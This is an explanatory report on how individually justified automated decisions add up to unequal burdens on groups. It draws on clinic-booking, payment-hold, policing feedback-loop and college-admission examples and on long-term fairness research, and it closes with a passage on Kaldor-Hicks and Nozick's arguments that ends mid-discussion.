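# How Individually Reasonable Automated Decisions Add Up to Unequal Burdens

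## What does it mean for reasonable decisions to add up to an unfair burden?

Many organisations use software to make or help make decisions, such as who gets a loan, which broken power line a crew repairs first, or which online posts are removed. Such a system can make thousands of decisions that are each reasonable but together burden one group of people much more than another. Computer scientists study this problem as part of long-term fairness, a branch of machine learning research on how systems treat groups over months or years. Sociologists described a similar pattern much earlier in schools, workplaces and courts, and called it cumulative disadvantage.

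At a hypothetical clinic, booking software offers each patient either an early appointment or one ten days later, and staff step in only when a patient complains. The software gives the early slots to patients who are likely to turn up, so that fewer slots are wasted. One patient lives on the south side of town and depends on an hourly bus. In February she gets a late slot because she missed an appointment in December. In May she gets another because she didn't confirm by text message. In September the bus timetable changes and she arrives too late to be seen, so she gets a third late slot when she books again in October. She has now waited thirty extra days, and a manager who looked up any of the three bookings would find a good reason for the delay. Many of her neighbours have similar records, while people on the north side mostly drive, miss fewer appointments and seldom get late slots.

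### Burdens, totals and drift

Each late slot is a *burden*, meaning a cost that a decision puts on a person. Refusals, removals and penalties are burdens too. A person's *cumulative burden* is the sum of the burdens she has received over a stated period, weighted if some matter more than others. For the south-side patient it stands at thirty days by October. The *group gap* is the difference between two groups in average cumulative burden. In symbols, with $b_{i,t}$ for the burden on person $i$ in month $t$ and $w_t$ for its weight:

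$$B_i(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,b_{i,t} \qquad\qquad G(T)=\overline{B}_{\text{south}}(T)-\overline{B}_{\text{north}}(T)$$

The bar denotes an average over everyone in the group. *Distributional drift* is growth of the gap $G(T)$ over time. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes similar definitions from several teams, who measure long-term bias as the difference between groups in a running sum, such as the sum of the rates at which each group receives some benefit.

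The clinic's manager, who looks up one booking at a time, practises *per-decision review*, in which someone checks whether each decision, taken alone, was correct or justified. An appeals officer does the same. This kind of review catches mistakes well, but it doesn't require anyone to add up $B_i(T)$.

Engineers often use the word "drift" differently, to mean a change in a model's input data after training. *Data shift* is a clearer name for that. Gohar and colleagues treat it as a separate setting, in which the conditions of use differ systematically from the conditions of training. Drift in this report's sense and data shift can each happen without the other. If the clinic's patients behave next year exactly as they did this year, the data have not shifted, but the gap still grows with every month of bookings. If a flu season makes everyone in town miss more appointments, the software's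 predictions become less accurate, but the gap may hardly change. Drift and data shift occur together when decisions change the later data, as when a patient gives up on the clinic after her third late slot. This feedback is one of several ways in which small differences grow, but drift can occur without it.

### Three fairness criteria and the single decision

Suppose 250 patients live on each side of town and each makes four requests a year. Suppose the clinic could also find out, for every request, whether the patient would have turned up for an early slot. One year might look like this.

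| | North side | South side |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests where the patient would have turned up | 900 | 600 |
| Early slots, all requests | 900 (90%) | 750 (75%) |
| Early slots, where the patient would have turned up | 855 of 900 (95%) | 570 of 600 (95%) |
| Late slots | 100 | 250 |
| Extra waiting per patient | 4 days | 10 days |

*Demographic parity* requires that groups receive the favourable outcome at equal rates. The clinic fails this test because 90 percent of one group got an early slot, compared with 75 percent of the other. *Equal opportunity* requires equal rates only among the qualified members of each group. If "qualified" means that the patient would have turned up, the clinic passes, with a rate of 95 percent in both groups. It would also pass *equalized odds*, a stricter test that *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis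 on the safety and fairness of autonomous systems, describes as equal error rates across groups. Of the patients who would have stayed away, 45 percent in each group got an early slot.

*Disparate impact* is a legal theory under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. How much force the theory has depends on the country, the field and the year. It has no formula of its own, but lawyers and auditors often begin with the ratio of the two success rates. Here that is 75 divided by 90, or 0.83, which is above the 0.8 threshold in the four-fifths rule of thumb that American regulators adopted for hiring in 1978.

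The clinic does fairly well on paper, but the south side gets 250 of the 350 late slots, about 71 percent of the waiting. The same bookings that give a mild-sounding ratio of 0.83 in early slots give a ratio of 2.5 in late ones. After one year, the gap between the groups is six days per patient. If nothing about the town or the software changes, it is thirty days after five years, while every percentage in the table stays the same. The gap widens because the clinic keeps treating the two sides slightly differently and the days add up.

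An auditor who insisted on demographic parity would have caught this clinic from one year's data, without adding up anybody's waiting. But the same auditor would miss the problem if the software gave early slots to 90 percent of requests from both sides, and south-side patients, who are in poorer health, made eight requests a year instead of four. Demographic parity would hold at each decision, yet the south side would still wait eight days a year per patient, compared with four on the north side, because a rate per decision leaves out how many decisions each person goes through.

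None of the three criteria rules out counting over a longer period, but people mostly apply them to one decision point at one time. Gohar and colleagues find that most work on fairness in machine learning assumes a constant environment and judges a system by a "single snapshot". They also point to studies in which enforcing such a criterion at one moment failed to secure fairness later and sometimes made matters worse. *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), a report by an expert panel of the National Research Council in the United States, made a similar complaint about American law. The panel wrote that lawyers there conceive of discrimination as an event at a specific time and place, and that the standards for disparate impact "typically focus only on the current environment". The panel was thinking mainly of harms that pass between generations or from housing into schooling, which are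 much broader than one clinic's bookings, but in both cases looking at a single moment misses harm that builds up over time.

### Kahn's railway

The problem of small choices adding up to an unwelcome result is older than automated decisions. Alfred E. Kahn, an economist at Cornell University, described it in "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", published in the journal *Kyklos* in 1966. His example was the railway to his own town of Ithaca, New York, a story retold in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). The train was the only way to reach Ithaca in all seasons and weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane whenever they could. Fares no longer covered the cost, and the railway closed the line in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay.

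Neither the travellers nor the railway acted foolishly. A traveller who drove to Ithaca on a fine day could not have saved the line by taking the train instead, and had no reason to think about its survival. The railway faced one large decision, whether to run the service or end it, and could judge demand only by the tickets people bought. Kahn's general point is that if a hundred consumers each choose *x*, and the market responds with a large outcome *X* equal to 100*x*, those hundred people would not necessarily have voted for *X* if asked. He wrote that "the consumer can be victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which he chooses.

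In his later textbook on regulation, Kahn tests such cases by asking how much each resident would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. If the pledges total more than the residents actually spent on fares, the closure was to that extent a market failure. In 1982 the ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's idea to the environment. Between 1950 and 1970, nearly half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts disappeared through hundreds of separate conversions of small tracts, though no one had decided to destroy half the marshes.

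In Kahn's case, as at the clinic, separate decisions add up to a loss, but his case doesn't address who bears it. In Ithaca, the travellers whose choices closed the line were the same people who then missed it, and nobody preferred the outcome. The clinic's patients did not choose the booking rule, and the north side benefits from it. The pledge test would not reveal this inequality either, because it adds up what everyone would pay, so its result is the same whether the loss falls evenly or only on the few residents without a car. Nor does the inequality depend on inefficiency. The clinic may be filling as many slots as any clinic could and keeping total waiting as low as possible, while one side of town still does most of the waiting.

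### Cumulative disadvantage

Sociologists have also asked who gains and who loses. Robert K. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), defined cumulative advantage as a process in which early advantages in training, position and resources bring further advantages, so that gaps between the haves and the have-nots "widen until dampened by countervailing processes". One of his examples is a pair of papers that the biologists Richard Lewontin and John Hubby wrote together and published back to back, taking turns as first author. Other scientists cited the paper with Lewontin's name first about 525 times and the other about 310 times. Lewontin was already well known among the population geneticists who read the work, and it is normal for a reader to remember a familiar name. *Cumulative (Dis)Advantage and the Matthew Effect in Life-Course Analysis* (Bask and Bask, 2015) quotes a working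 criterion from Thomas DiPrete and Gregory Eirich's 2006 review of such research, which is that the process magnifies small differences over time and makes it hard for whoever is behind to catch up. The paper also distinguishes accumulation, which happens within one life, from a widening gap, which is between two or more lives. Neither implies the other. The same distinction applies to the clinic, where everyone's total of waiting days can rise while the gap between groups shrinks.

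A gap, once open, does not necessarily keep growing. Merton himself warned against projecting a local trend indefinitely. The evidence on real cases was also thin for a long time. The National Research Council cited work showing that very small biases at each level of an organisation can produce a large bias at the top, and suggested that small racial disparities at almost every stage of the juvenile justice system may compound in the same way. But the panel called its own chapter on the subject "necessarily quite speculative" and found few studies that credibly traced an effect of discrimination through time.

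### What would count as evidence

To show drift, a researcher needs a gap in totals, measured over time, that a review of single decisions would have missed. If reviewers sample the clinic's late slots and find that half were based on wrong records, the clinic has an error problem, which ordinary review of single decisions would fix. The researcher may find a gap in one month of bookings or one storm's worth of repairs, but she needs totals from several dates to show that it grew. She also needs records that link decisions to the people they affected, because a list of bookings without patients gives only rates.

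Chance can also produce unequal outcomes. Cano Córdoba gives the example of a company that must choose fairly between two groups of job candidates. After considering three candidates from each group, it has hired one from group A and two from group B. The hiring rates differ by a third, but with so few candidates this is little evidence of bias. If the rates still differ by a third after 1,000 candidates, it becomes reasonable to infer an underlying bias. He also argues that a large disparity after many decisions is a problem in itself, even if the two rates would eventually have converged.

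Totals differ from rates in that a gap in totals can grow by luck alone. Suppose the clinic gave late slots to both sides at the same rate, 17.5 percent, and each request were independent. Luck would typically produce a gap of around 0.7 days per patient after one year and 1.5 days after five, because chance gaps grow with the square root of time. A steady difference in treatment produces a gap that grows in proportion to time. The clinic's gaps of six days after one year and thirty after five are far larger than luck would produce.

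The choice of period can also change the result. In another of Cano Córdoba's examples, the company accepts half of group A's candidates throughout, but accepts 35 percent of group B's in the first 1,000 decisions and 72 percent in the next 1,000. Someone who looked only at the second batch would see a 22-point advantage for group B. Over both batches, the two groups' acceptance rates are within about four points of each other, provided similar numbers of group B candidates applied each time. The definition of cumulative burden includes the words "over a stated period" because a researcher who picks the period after seeing the data can make a gap appear or disappear.

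Research on hiring by people, without automation, offers a good model for this kind of evidence. Economists usually test employers for discrimination by comparing their responses to applications that differ only in, say, race. The economics paper *Systemic Discrimination* proposes an Iterated Audit, which extends this test across several rounds of hiring, and reports a field experiment of this kind. Employers discriminated more against Black applicants who had no experience, which denied those applicants the chance to gain experience that later employers rewarded heavily. A conventional audit of the later round would hold experience fixed and so miss the part of the disparity caused by unequal access to it. Later employers have an ordinary business reason to prefer experienced staff, but the disadvantage they add to began with discrimination in the earlier round.

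## How do small differences grow into large ones?

At the clinic, the gap between the two sides of town grew because the same small difference in treatment recurred every month. Small differences can also grow when a count of past burdens triggers a further penalty, when one system's output becomes another's input, or when decisions change the data used in later decisions. Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, but each increases differences in its own way and has different limits.

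### Addition

Suppose a payments company uses software to decide which transfers to hold for a security check, and each customer makes 20 transfers a year. The software holds 5 percent of transfers made by customers in group A and 7 percent of those made by customers in group B. The average customer then has 1 transfer held per year in group A and 1.4 in group B.

As at the clinic, the gap between the groups grows steadily, from 0.4 holds after one year to 2 after five and 4 after ten, while the ratio stays at 1.4. The groups also become easier to tell apart. If one customer is picked at random from each group after one year, the customer from group B has more holds in 46 percent of pairs, fewer in 26 percent, and the same number in the rest. After ten years, the customer from group B has more holds in about 77 percent of pairs.

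These figures assume that every member of a group faces the same probability of a hold and that the decisions are independent, so one hold doesn't change the chance of the next. The averages would still hold without independence, but the results for thresholds depend on it much more.

### Threshold rules

A *threshold rule* triggers a further penalty once a count or score passes a set level. Social media companies use such rules when they suspend accounts after a set number of strikes. Suppose the payments company freezes an account after three holds in a year. If $p$ is the probability of a hold, the chance of exactly $k$ holds in 20 transfers is

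$$P(k)=\binom{20}{k}p^k(1-p)^{20-k}$$

The share of customers with no holds is $0.95^{20}$, or about 35.8 percent, in group A and $0.93^{20}$, or about 23.4 percent, in group B. After subtracting the customers with none, one or two, about 7.5 percent of group A and 16.1 percent of group B have three or more holds, which freeze their accounts. Group B therefore has 1.4 times as many holds per customer as group A, but 2.1 times as many frozen accounts.

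The ratio depends on where the company sets the threshold:

| Holds needed for a freeze | Group A frozen | Group B frozen | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.2% | 76.6% | 1.2 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 26.4% | 41.3% | 1.6 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 7.5% | 16.1% | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 0.26% | 1.07% | 4.2 | 0.8 |

Making the rule more lenient freezes fewer accounts in both groups but raises group B's share of the frozen accounts. Three holds require three separate chance events, each 1.4 times as likely in group B. If holds were very rare, an account in group B would be about 2.7 times (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4) as likely to get three.

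At the opposite extreme from independent holds, the software would hold every transfer by 5 percent of group A and 7 percent of group B, and none by anyone else. The averages would still be 1.0 and 1.4, but the shares with three or more holds would be 5 and 7 percent, and the ratio would be back to 1.4. Real holds probably fall somewhere between these extremes, because whatever made an account look suspicious one month is often still there the next. So you can't work out the effect of a threshold from average rates alone.

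### Scarce places

Public agencies often rank people by a score and serve them from the top until the places run out, which makes the last place a threshold. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, worked out what happens to two groups as places become scarcer. In their model each person has a true level of risk $Z$, which follows a bell curve in each group, and the average risk in one group is higher by an amount $\Delta$. The agency sees only a score $Y$, which mixes the true risk with random noise $\varepsilon$. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how faithfully the score tracks the risk. The agency selects everyone whose score exceeds a cut-off $t$, and $D$ is the share selected from the higher-risk group divided by the share selected from the lower-risk group. For high cut-offs,

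$$Y=\rho Z+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\varepsilon \qquad\qquad D=\frac{P(Y_{\text{higher}}>t)}{P(Y_{\text{lower}}>t)}\;\propto\; e^{\,t\rho\Delta}$$

Small differences grow because a bell curve thins out faster the further one goes from its middle. A high cut-off is further from the middle of the lower-risk group's curve, so a smaller share of that group is above it. A more accurate score restores the difference between the groups that noise had blurred. Removing bias from the data may shrink $\Delta$, but scarcity and accuracy enlarge whatever gap remains.

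One simulation had no noise and set the group averages half a standard deviation apart. When there were places for 95 percent of people, 97.4 percent of one group and 92.6 percent of the other received one, a ratio of 1.05. When there were places for only 5 percent, the shares were 7.4 and 2.6 percent, a ratio of 2.8. If the score had a correlation of only 0.4 with true risk, the same model would give a ratio of about 1.5. The ratio grows exponentially with the cut-off, but the cut-off rises slowly as places become scarcer, so going from one place per twenty people to one per thousand would only double the ratio, to about 5.6.

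Moon and colleagues then analysed two sets of public-sector records. The first covered 583 families at a child welfare agency in Toronto. A language model read 37,201 case notes and marked whether each recorded progress towards the family's goals. A family's risk score was the share of its notes without progress. Families served by inner-city teams had somewhat higher average scores than the others (0.443 against 0.385). If there had been places for 5 percent of families, 9.1 percent of the inner-city families would have been above the cut-off, compared with 3.2 percent of the others. The second set came from an American cancer registry. A model that did not use race as an input predicted which of 135,482 breast cancer patients would die of the disease within five years. With places for 5 percent of patients, it selected 8.8 percent of Black patients and 4.5 percent of White patients.

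Both tests support the claim about scarcity, though the Toronto ratio is based on only about 29 families. The claim about accuracy has weaker support, because the researchers added random noise to finished scores and did not observe any agency before and after it adopted a better model. Whether a larger ratio is a burden depends on what selection brings. It burdens the higher-scoring group if selection leads to an unwelcome investigation, but it favours Black patients, whose predicted risk is higher, if selection leads to earlier cancer treatment.

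### Chains

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proves that an organisation's scoring systems can each be fair on their own but unfair when combined, so checking each one separately is not enough. The paper's main standard is individual fairness, which requires people who are similar for the task at hand to have similar chances of each outcome.

One example from the research is a web page with room for a single advertisement. Suppose two women are equally qualified for a job, and the employer bids to reach each of them with probability 50 percent. A seller of household goods bids with probability 80 percent for the woman who has just had a baby and 20 percent for the other, because new parents buy more. The seller bids more money, so it wins whenever both bid. The new mother sees the job advertisement 10 percent of the time, and the other woman sees it 40 percent of the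 time. Each advertiser treated the two women fairly for its own purpose, but the seller's bids left the employer with less chance of reaching the new mother. An employer who noticed that too few women saw the advertisement might bid more for women in general. Its figures for men and women would even out, but it would do this by reaching more women without young children and would still miss the mothers.

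Groups with equal admission rates at each college can also have unequal chances of being rejected everywhere. Suppose every student in one group is middling and has a 75 percent chance of admission at each of two colleges. In another group, half the students are strong and certain to get in, and half are weak and have a 50 percent chance at each college. Each college admits 75 percent of both groups. If the colleges decide independently, which real institutions often don't, 12.5 percent of the mixed group get no offer, twice the 6.25 percent in the middling group.

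Dwork and Ilvento regard this failure as partly a technicality, since the chances of strong and weak students differ by 50 points at one college but by only 25 after two. The failure still shows that outcomes depend heavily on how decisions combine. If students had to pass two such tests in a row, such as for admission and then financial aid, 56.25 percent of the middling group and 62.5 percent of the mixed group would succeed, so the mixed group would now have the advantage.

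Credit scores are a common example of a chain. Lenders use them, as do some landlords, insurers and employers, so one low score can lead to a refused loan, a refused flat and a higher insurance premium. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, call this cascading algorithmic bias. They found it in several of the 15 American lawsuits, complaints and regulatory actions they studied. In one, rental applicants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent, whose software scores prospective tenants. The applicants argued that the software relied on credit histories, which are worse on average among Black, Hispanic and low-income applicants, and that it made too little allowance for housing vouchers, which guarantee the landlord a monthly payment. SafeRent settled in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change how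 it screens voucher holders.

A settlement does not establish that bias compounded, and the legal record contains little evidence measuring whether it did. To show compounding, an investigator has to establish that one score is biased and then trace its effect through each system that uses it. Chien and colleagues report that enforcement agencies lack methods for this, partly because most research has tried to correct the biased score rather than trace its effects downstream. Investigators can also stop early when an inherited score explains a decision. When New York's financial regulator investigated complaints about the Apple Card, the bank could explain each decision by factors such as credit score, income and missed payments, and the regulator found no unlawful discrimination. That finding addresses whether the bank treated applicants with similar records alike, but it doesn't explain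 how the records came to differ.

### Feedback loops

In a *feedback loop*, past decisions change the data or the people that later decisions depend on. The best-known model of a feedback loop concerns predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to choose where officers patrol, though the officers still decide whom to stop and arrest. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this process as a Pólya urn, a container of coloured balls. Gohar and colleagues list such urns among the standard tools for studying how early advantages reinforce themselves.

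In a simple model, a police department has one officer and two districts, East and West. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in East and a black ball for each crime on record in West. Every morning the department draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. It adds nothing for the other district, however much crime happened there.

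If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random level that depends on the starting counts. (The level is a draw from a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the initial numbers of red and black balls.) A city that starts with 60 red balls and 40 black will probably end up sending between 50 and 70 percent of its patrols to East. An officer who chose districts by tossing a coin would soon collect data showing that the rates were equal.

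If crime rates differ even slightly between two areas, the model eventually sends nearly all patrols to the area with the higher rate. Suppose a visit to East turns up a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to West 11 percent of the time. If patrols were proportional to crime, West would get 52.4 percent of them. Instead, its share tends to 100 percent, because more recorded crime brings more patrols, which record more crime, and no information arrives from East to correct the imbalance.

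The plain urn can take a very long time to reach that result. On the average path from an even start, East's records would have to grow about 58-fold before West received even 60 percent of patrols. The process speeds up if old records expire, since each new one then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn of this kind for 1,000 days, using estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. An area that deserved 56.7 percent of patrols ended up with all of them.

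Most police records also include crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where officers go. In the model, these reports greatly weaken the loop. When reported and discovered crimes get equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula sends 53.6 percent of patrols to West, slightly more than the correct 52.4 percent. This result assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that predicts crime from the times, places and types of past incidents. It seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reported incidents.

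Their correction discards a larger share of discovered crimes where patrols are more frequent. Suppose officers make 90 visits to East and 10 to West, and each visit to either district has a 10 percent chance of turning up a crime. They will find about nine crimes in East and one in West. If the department discards 90 percent of East's discoveries and 10 percent of West's, it keeps an average of 0.9 from each, matching the districts' equal rates. The department keeps all reports from residents. A police force could filter the data this way without altering the vendor's software. In the simulations, the predictions then fluctuated around the true rates. The correction may fail if officers or residents record crime at different rates in different places.

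### Later evidence on policing loops

Software companies disputed the assumptions behind such models, and *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two of their objections. PredPol said it did not use records of arrests, drug offences or traffic citations, which depend most on where police go. Defenders of the software also argued that patrols deter crime, so a visit might reduce later records. A trial of predictive policing in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of less crime. One in Pittsburgh reported that serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and 24 percent in chronic ones, with four arrests in 20,000 patrols. The Pittsburgh researchers chose their hot spots by predicting serious violent crime, because reports of it depend less on police presence (*Policing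 Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, 2020).

Predictions based on victims' reports can still be unfair. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá using survey data on how often victims in each district go to the police. The predicted hot spots shifted from districts with much crime and little reporting towards districts where more victims reported. The simulation did not include patrols, so this shift did not depend on a feedback loop.

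The most direct evidence comes from a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol to choose small areas for officers to visit between calls. In November 2019, the department changed the list of crimes used for the predictions. The program kept computing areas based on the old list but did not send them to officers, and Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, used these undelivered areas as a comparison group. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 areas delivered, which would weaken a feedback loop based on those crimes. Recorded traffic incidents seemed to rise, which would strengthen a loop based on traffic records. Racial disparities in arrests grew in both categories. For serious violent crime, this was because arrests of White people fell, so patrols that weaken the loop can still widen the gap in burdens.

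Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, ran PredPol's method on real crime records from Baltimore for 300 simulated days. They compared it with hot spot policing, a simpler method that sends patrols wherever recorded crime has been densest. Both methods had feedback problems. PredPol's method was fairer on average in most of the eight settings they tried, but inequality between neighbourhoods grew under it in all eight. The direction of the racial gap depended on the data, with patrols moving towards Black neighbourhoods when the records covered only aggravated assault, and towards White neighbourhoods in most settings when they covered all crimes. The simulation leaves out deterrence and treats the police database as a complete list of crimes, so it is stronger evidence that feedback loops vary than of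 what would happen in Baltimore.

### When the growth stops or reverses

If the payments company equalised its two rates after five years, the gap would stop growing but stay at two holds per person. It would shrink only if group B's rate fell below group A's, or if the company made up for the earlier holds.

With a lifetime count, almost everyone eventually crosses the threshold. If customers kept making transfers at the same rates, 58 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B would have three holds after three years, and more than 99 percent of both groups would after ten. By then the groups would barely differ in the share who had crossed, although members of group B would typically have lived with the penalty for longer. If the count restarts each year, the yearly shares stay at 7.5 percent for group A and 16.1 percent for group B.

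When an agency adds places, the ratio can shrink while the difference grows. In the simulation by Moon and colleagues, increasing places from 5 percent of people to half would cut the ratio from 2.8 to about 1.5 but widen the difference from about 5 percentage points to about 20. The researchers prefer the ratio because every difference in percentage points looks small when places are very scarce. They also suggest grouping people with similar scores into a band and drawing lots within it, which would narrow the ratio but sometimes pass over a person at higher risk.

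In a chain of decisions, further chances can narrow the gap between groups. As students apply to more colleges, everyone's chance of at least one offer approaches 100 percent, provided each student has some real chance each time. Dwork and Ilvento also show that if every student already has at least an even chance of an offer somewhere, adding another fair college that gives everyone at least an even chance keeps the whole system fair. Components that are unfair alone can offset one another. An inherited score has less influence when a later system uses better information, as when a landlord gives proper weight to a voucher.

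Feedback loops in automated decision-making can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias, according to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis that classifies them. A policing loop weakens when patrols deter the crimes being counted, or when the data come mainly from sources that patrols don't affect. In every Baltimore setting where the racial gap narrowed, however, patrols were moving towards the neighbourhoods that began with fewer police, so a longer run might have reached equality and then opened a gap in the opposite direction.

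## Does the total matter if every decision was justified?

Every mechanism that widens a group gap can operate without anyone making a mistake. The clinic's manager could agree that south-side patients wait ten days a year and north-side patients four, and still defend every booking. Two well-known arguments suggest that this defense is enough. The economist John Hicks thought that gains and losses would roughly even out across people if every choice did more good than harm. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick argued that if people start from a just situation and every step they take is just, the result is also just, however unequal it is.

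### Why gains and losses might even out

Almost every policy harms someone. When Britain repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, bread buyers gained and landowners lost. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting such a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. The winners don't actually have to pay, as The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains. Benefit-cost analysis applies roughly the same test by adding up what people would pay to have a change or to avoid it.

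The test measures the size of a gain but not who receives it. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939), Hicks accepted that an economy has indefinitely many efficient outcomes, which differ in who holds the wealth. Two years later he gave a reason not to worry much about how wealth is distributed. If a society adopted every change that passed the test, he wrote, there was a "strong probability" that almost everyone would be better off after enough time. The law professor Zachary Liscow quotes this passage and disputes it in *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018).

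Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, defend a modern version, in which we judge a whole portfolio of projects. They simulated portfolios of up to 100 public projects, each worth more than it cost, and drew the beneficiaries of each project at random. When everyone paid an equal share of the costs, everyone gained overall in most runs. When people paid in line with American income tax, about 90 percent of people gained, because the top tenth of earners paid some 70 percent of the costs but had the same chance of benefiting as anyone else. Even when each project had a 40 percent chance of costing more than it was worth, an average of 78 percent of people gained.

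Ignoring the total also avoids wasting appointments. The clinic could equalise its two sides by moving 75 early slots a year from north to south. If it picked the slots at random, about 71 of the 75 north-side patients who lost one would have turned up, but only 9 of the 75 south-side patients who gained one would, so about 62 more appointments would go to waste each year. A manager who expects burdens to even out anyway has a good reason to leave the slots where they are.

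### What correlation does to the argument

Let $s^2$ be the variance of one person's loss from a single decision, and $r$ the correlation between her losses from any two decisions. The variance of her average loss over $n$ decisions is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\left[\,n s^2+n(n-1)\,r s^2\right]=\frac{s^2}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,r s^2$$

Inside the brackets, the first term counts the $n$ losses one at a time and the second counts every pair of them. If $r$ is zero, the second term vanishes, and after 100 decisions the standard deviation, which measures how far people's averages spread out, is a tenth of $s$. If $r$ is 0.2, it is still about 0.46$s$ after 100 decisions, and further decisions cannot bring it below about 0.45$s$. A hundred decisions with that much correlation even out about as well as five independent ones.

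The number of people who end up losing also depends on the average gain. The table is based on an average net gain of one fifth of $s$ per decision, with gains following a bell curve.

| Number of decisions | Net losers if r = 0 | Net losers if r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 100 | 2% | 33% |
| 1,000 | almost none | 33% |

Hicks was right about the middle column, but in the right-hand column a third of people lose no matter how long the process runs, and they are mostly the same people throughout.

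Even a correlation that looks negligible can do this. North-side patients at the clinic get a late slot for 10 percent of requests and south-side patients for 25 percent. If nothing else links one booking to the next, the correlation between two requests by the same patient is only about 0.04. Yet after 100 requests, the average north-side patient has had 10 late slots and the average south-side patient has had 25. Over many requests, individual patients' luck averages out, but the difference between the two sides remains.

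Zerbe and Scott accept that their result depends on uncorrelated benefits and that real projects don't meet this condition. They also simulated a weaker condition, in which winning on one project raised a person's chances on the next and losing lowered them. When each win or loss changed the odds by less than 10 percent, at least nine tenths of people came out ahead in 91 percent of runs. When the change could be up to 30 percent, that happened in only 60 percent of runs. Zerbe and Scott find these results fairly reassuring, but everyone in the simulation started with the same odds, and the early winners were just lucky. Software that applies one rule to the same characteristics every time favours the same people from the first decision. The correlation can also extend across organisations that use the same software, a problem studied by the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman.

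### When efficient choices favour the rich

Liscow argues that one source of correlation is built into benefit-cost analysis. His main example is a factory that could stop its pollution by spending $5,000 on filters. If the smoke forces a laundromat to buy a $10,000 air purifier, the efficient rule makes the factory liable whether the laundromat's owner is rich or poor, because a dollar of profit is worth a dollar to both. But if the smoke harms only a homeowner's health, a rich homeowner might pay $10,000 for clean air, while a poor one, who has more urgent uses for her money, might pay $2,500. The efficient rule then protects only the rich homeowner, at no charge, even if the smoke makes both equally ill.

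Gains could plausibly even out between rich and poor over many disputes about profits. We can't expect the same over many decisions about health, parks or safety, because income pushes the result in the same direction nearly every time.

Liscow gives a real example from transport. Guidance from the US Department of Transportation in 2016 put a higher value on an hour saved for passengers on planes and high-speed trains than for other travellers between cities, explicitly because those passengers had higher incomes. Applicants to the federal TIGER grant programme had to use these values in their benefit-cost analyses. Suppose an airport project and a bus project each cost $10 million and save passengers 400,000 hours, with invented values of $40 an hour for the airport passengers and $20 for the bus passengers. An auditor would find nothing wrong with either calculation, but the airport project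 passes with benefits of $16 million and the bus project fails with $8 million.

The example shows a bias in the method, but it doesn't measure how much money went to richer travellers as a result. Liscow notes that agencies often use one average value for everyone, as the Environmental Protection Agency does when it values lives, and that poor areas may get worse services for reasons unrelated to efficiency analysis.

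Choi (2023), in *A Limited Defense of Efficiency Against Charges of Incoherency and Bias*, replies that critics usually forget to ask who pays, and that it makes little sense to call a policy biased towards the rich if the rich also fund it. He adds that, on Liscow's definition, protecting everyone's property equally would count as biased. Liscow objects to benefits that the rich do not pay for, and he points out that the federal government rarely recovers its transport spending through fares. But the government raises much of its revenue from high earners, so their disagreement depends partly on whether the rich pay more tax when they receive more.

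Many economists give a broader answer: make each policy efficient, and use taxes and transfers to compensate the losers. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two law and economics scholars, argued that this is a less wasteful way to help the poor. If courts awarded extra damages to poor accident victims, people would have less reason to earn more, as they do under a redistributive tax, but drivers would also spend too much on safety.

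Liscow doesn't contest this reasoning, but he questions whether the compensation arrives and assumes for his own analysis that losses "stick". The evidence is limited and mixed. In his study of court orders that raised school funding, mostly to the benefit of poor people, he found no offsetting changes in taxes or spending even decades later. Another study found that cash welfare spending fell when courts ordered more spending on prisons, so one poor group seems to have gained at another's expense.

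Even a generous tax system would not make up for much of the burden that automated decisions place on people. The tax authority knows a south-side patient's income but not that she waited thirty extra days for appointments, and the clinic cannot tax north-side residents to compensate her. Someone has to add up burdens like hers before anyone can compensate people for them.

### Just steps and background justice

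In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argues that "whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just." He asks readers to start from whatever distribution of wealth they consider fair. A million fans then each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Each fan chose to pay, and nobody else lost anything that was theirs. Anyone who wanted to restore the original distribution would have to keep interfering with what people freely do with their own money. On this view, a total can't be unjust by itself, even if gains and losses never even out, so a critic has to find an unjust step.

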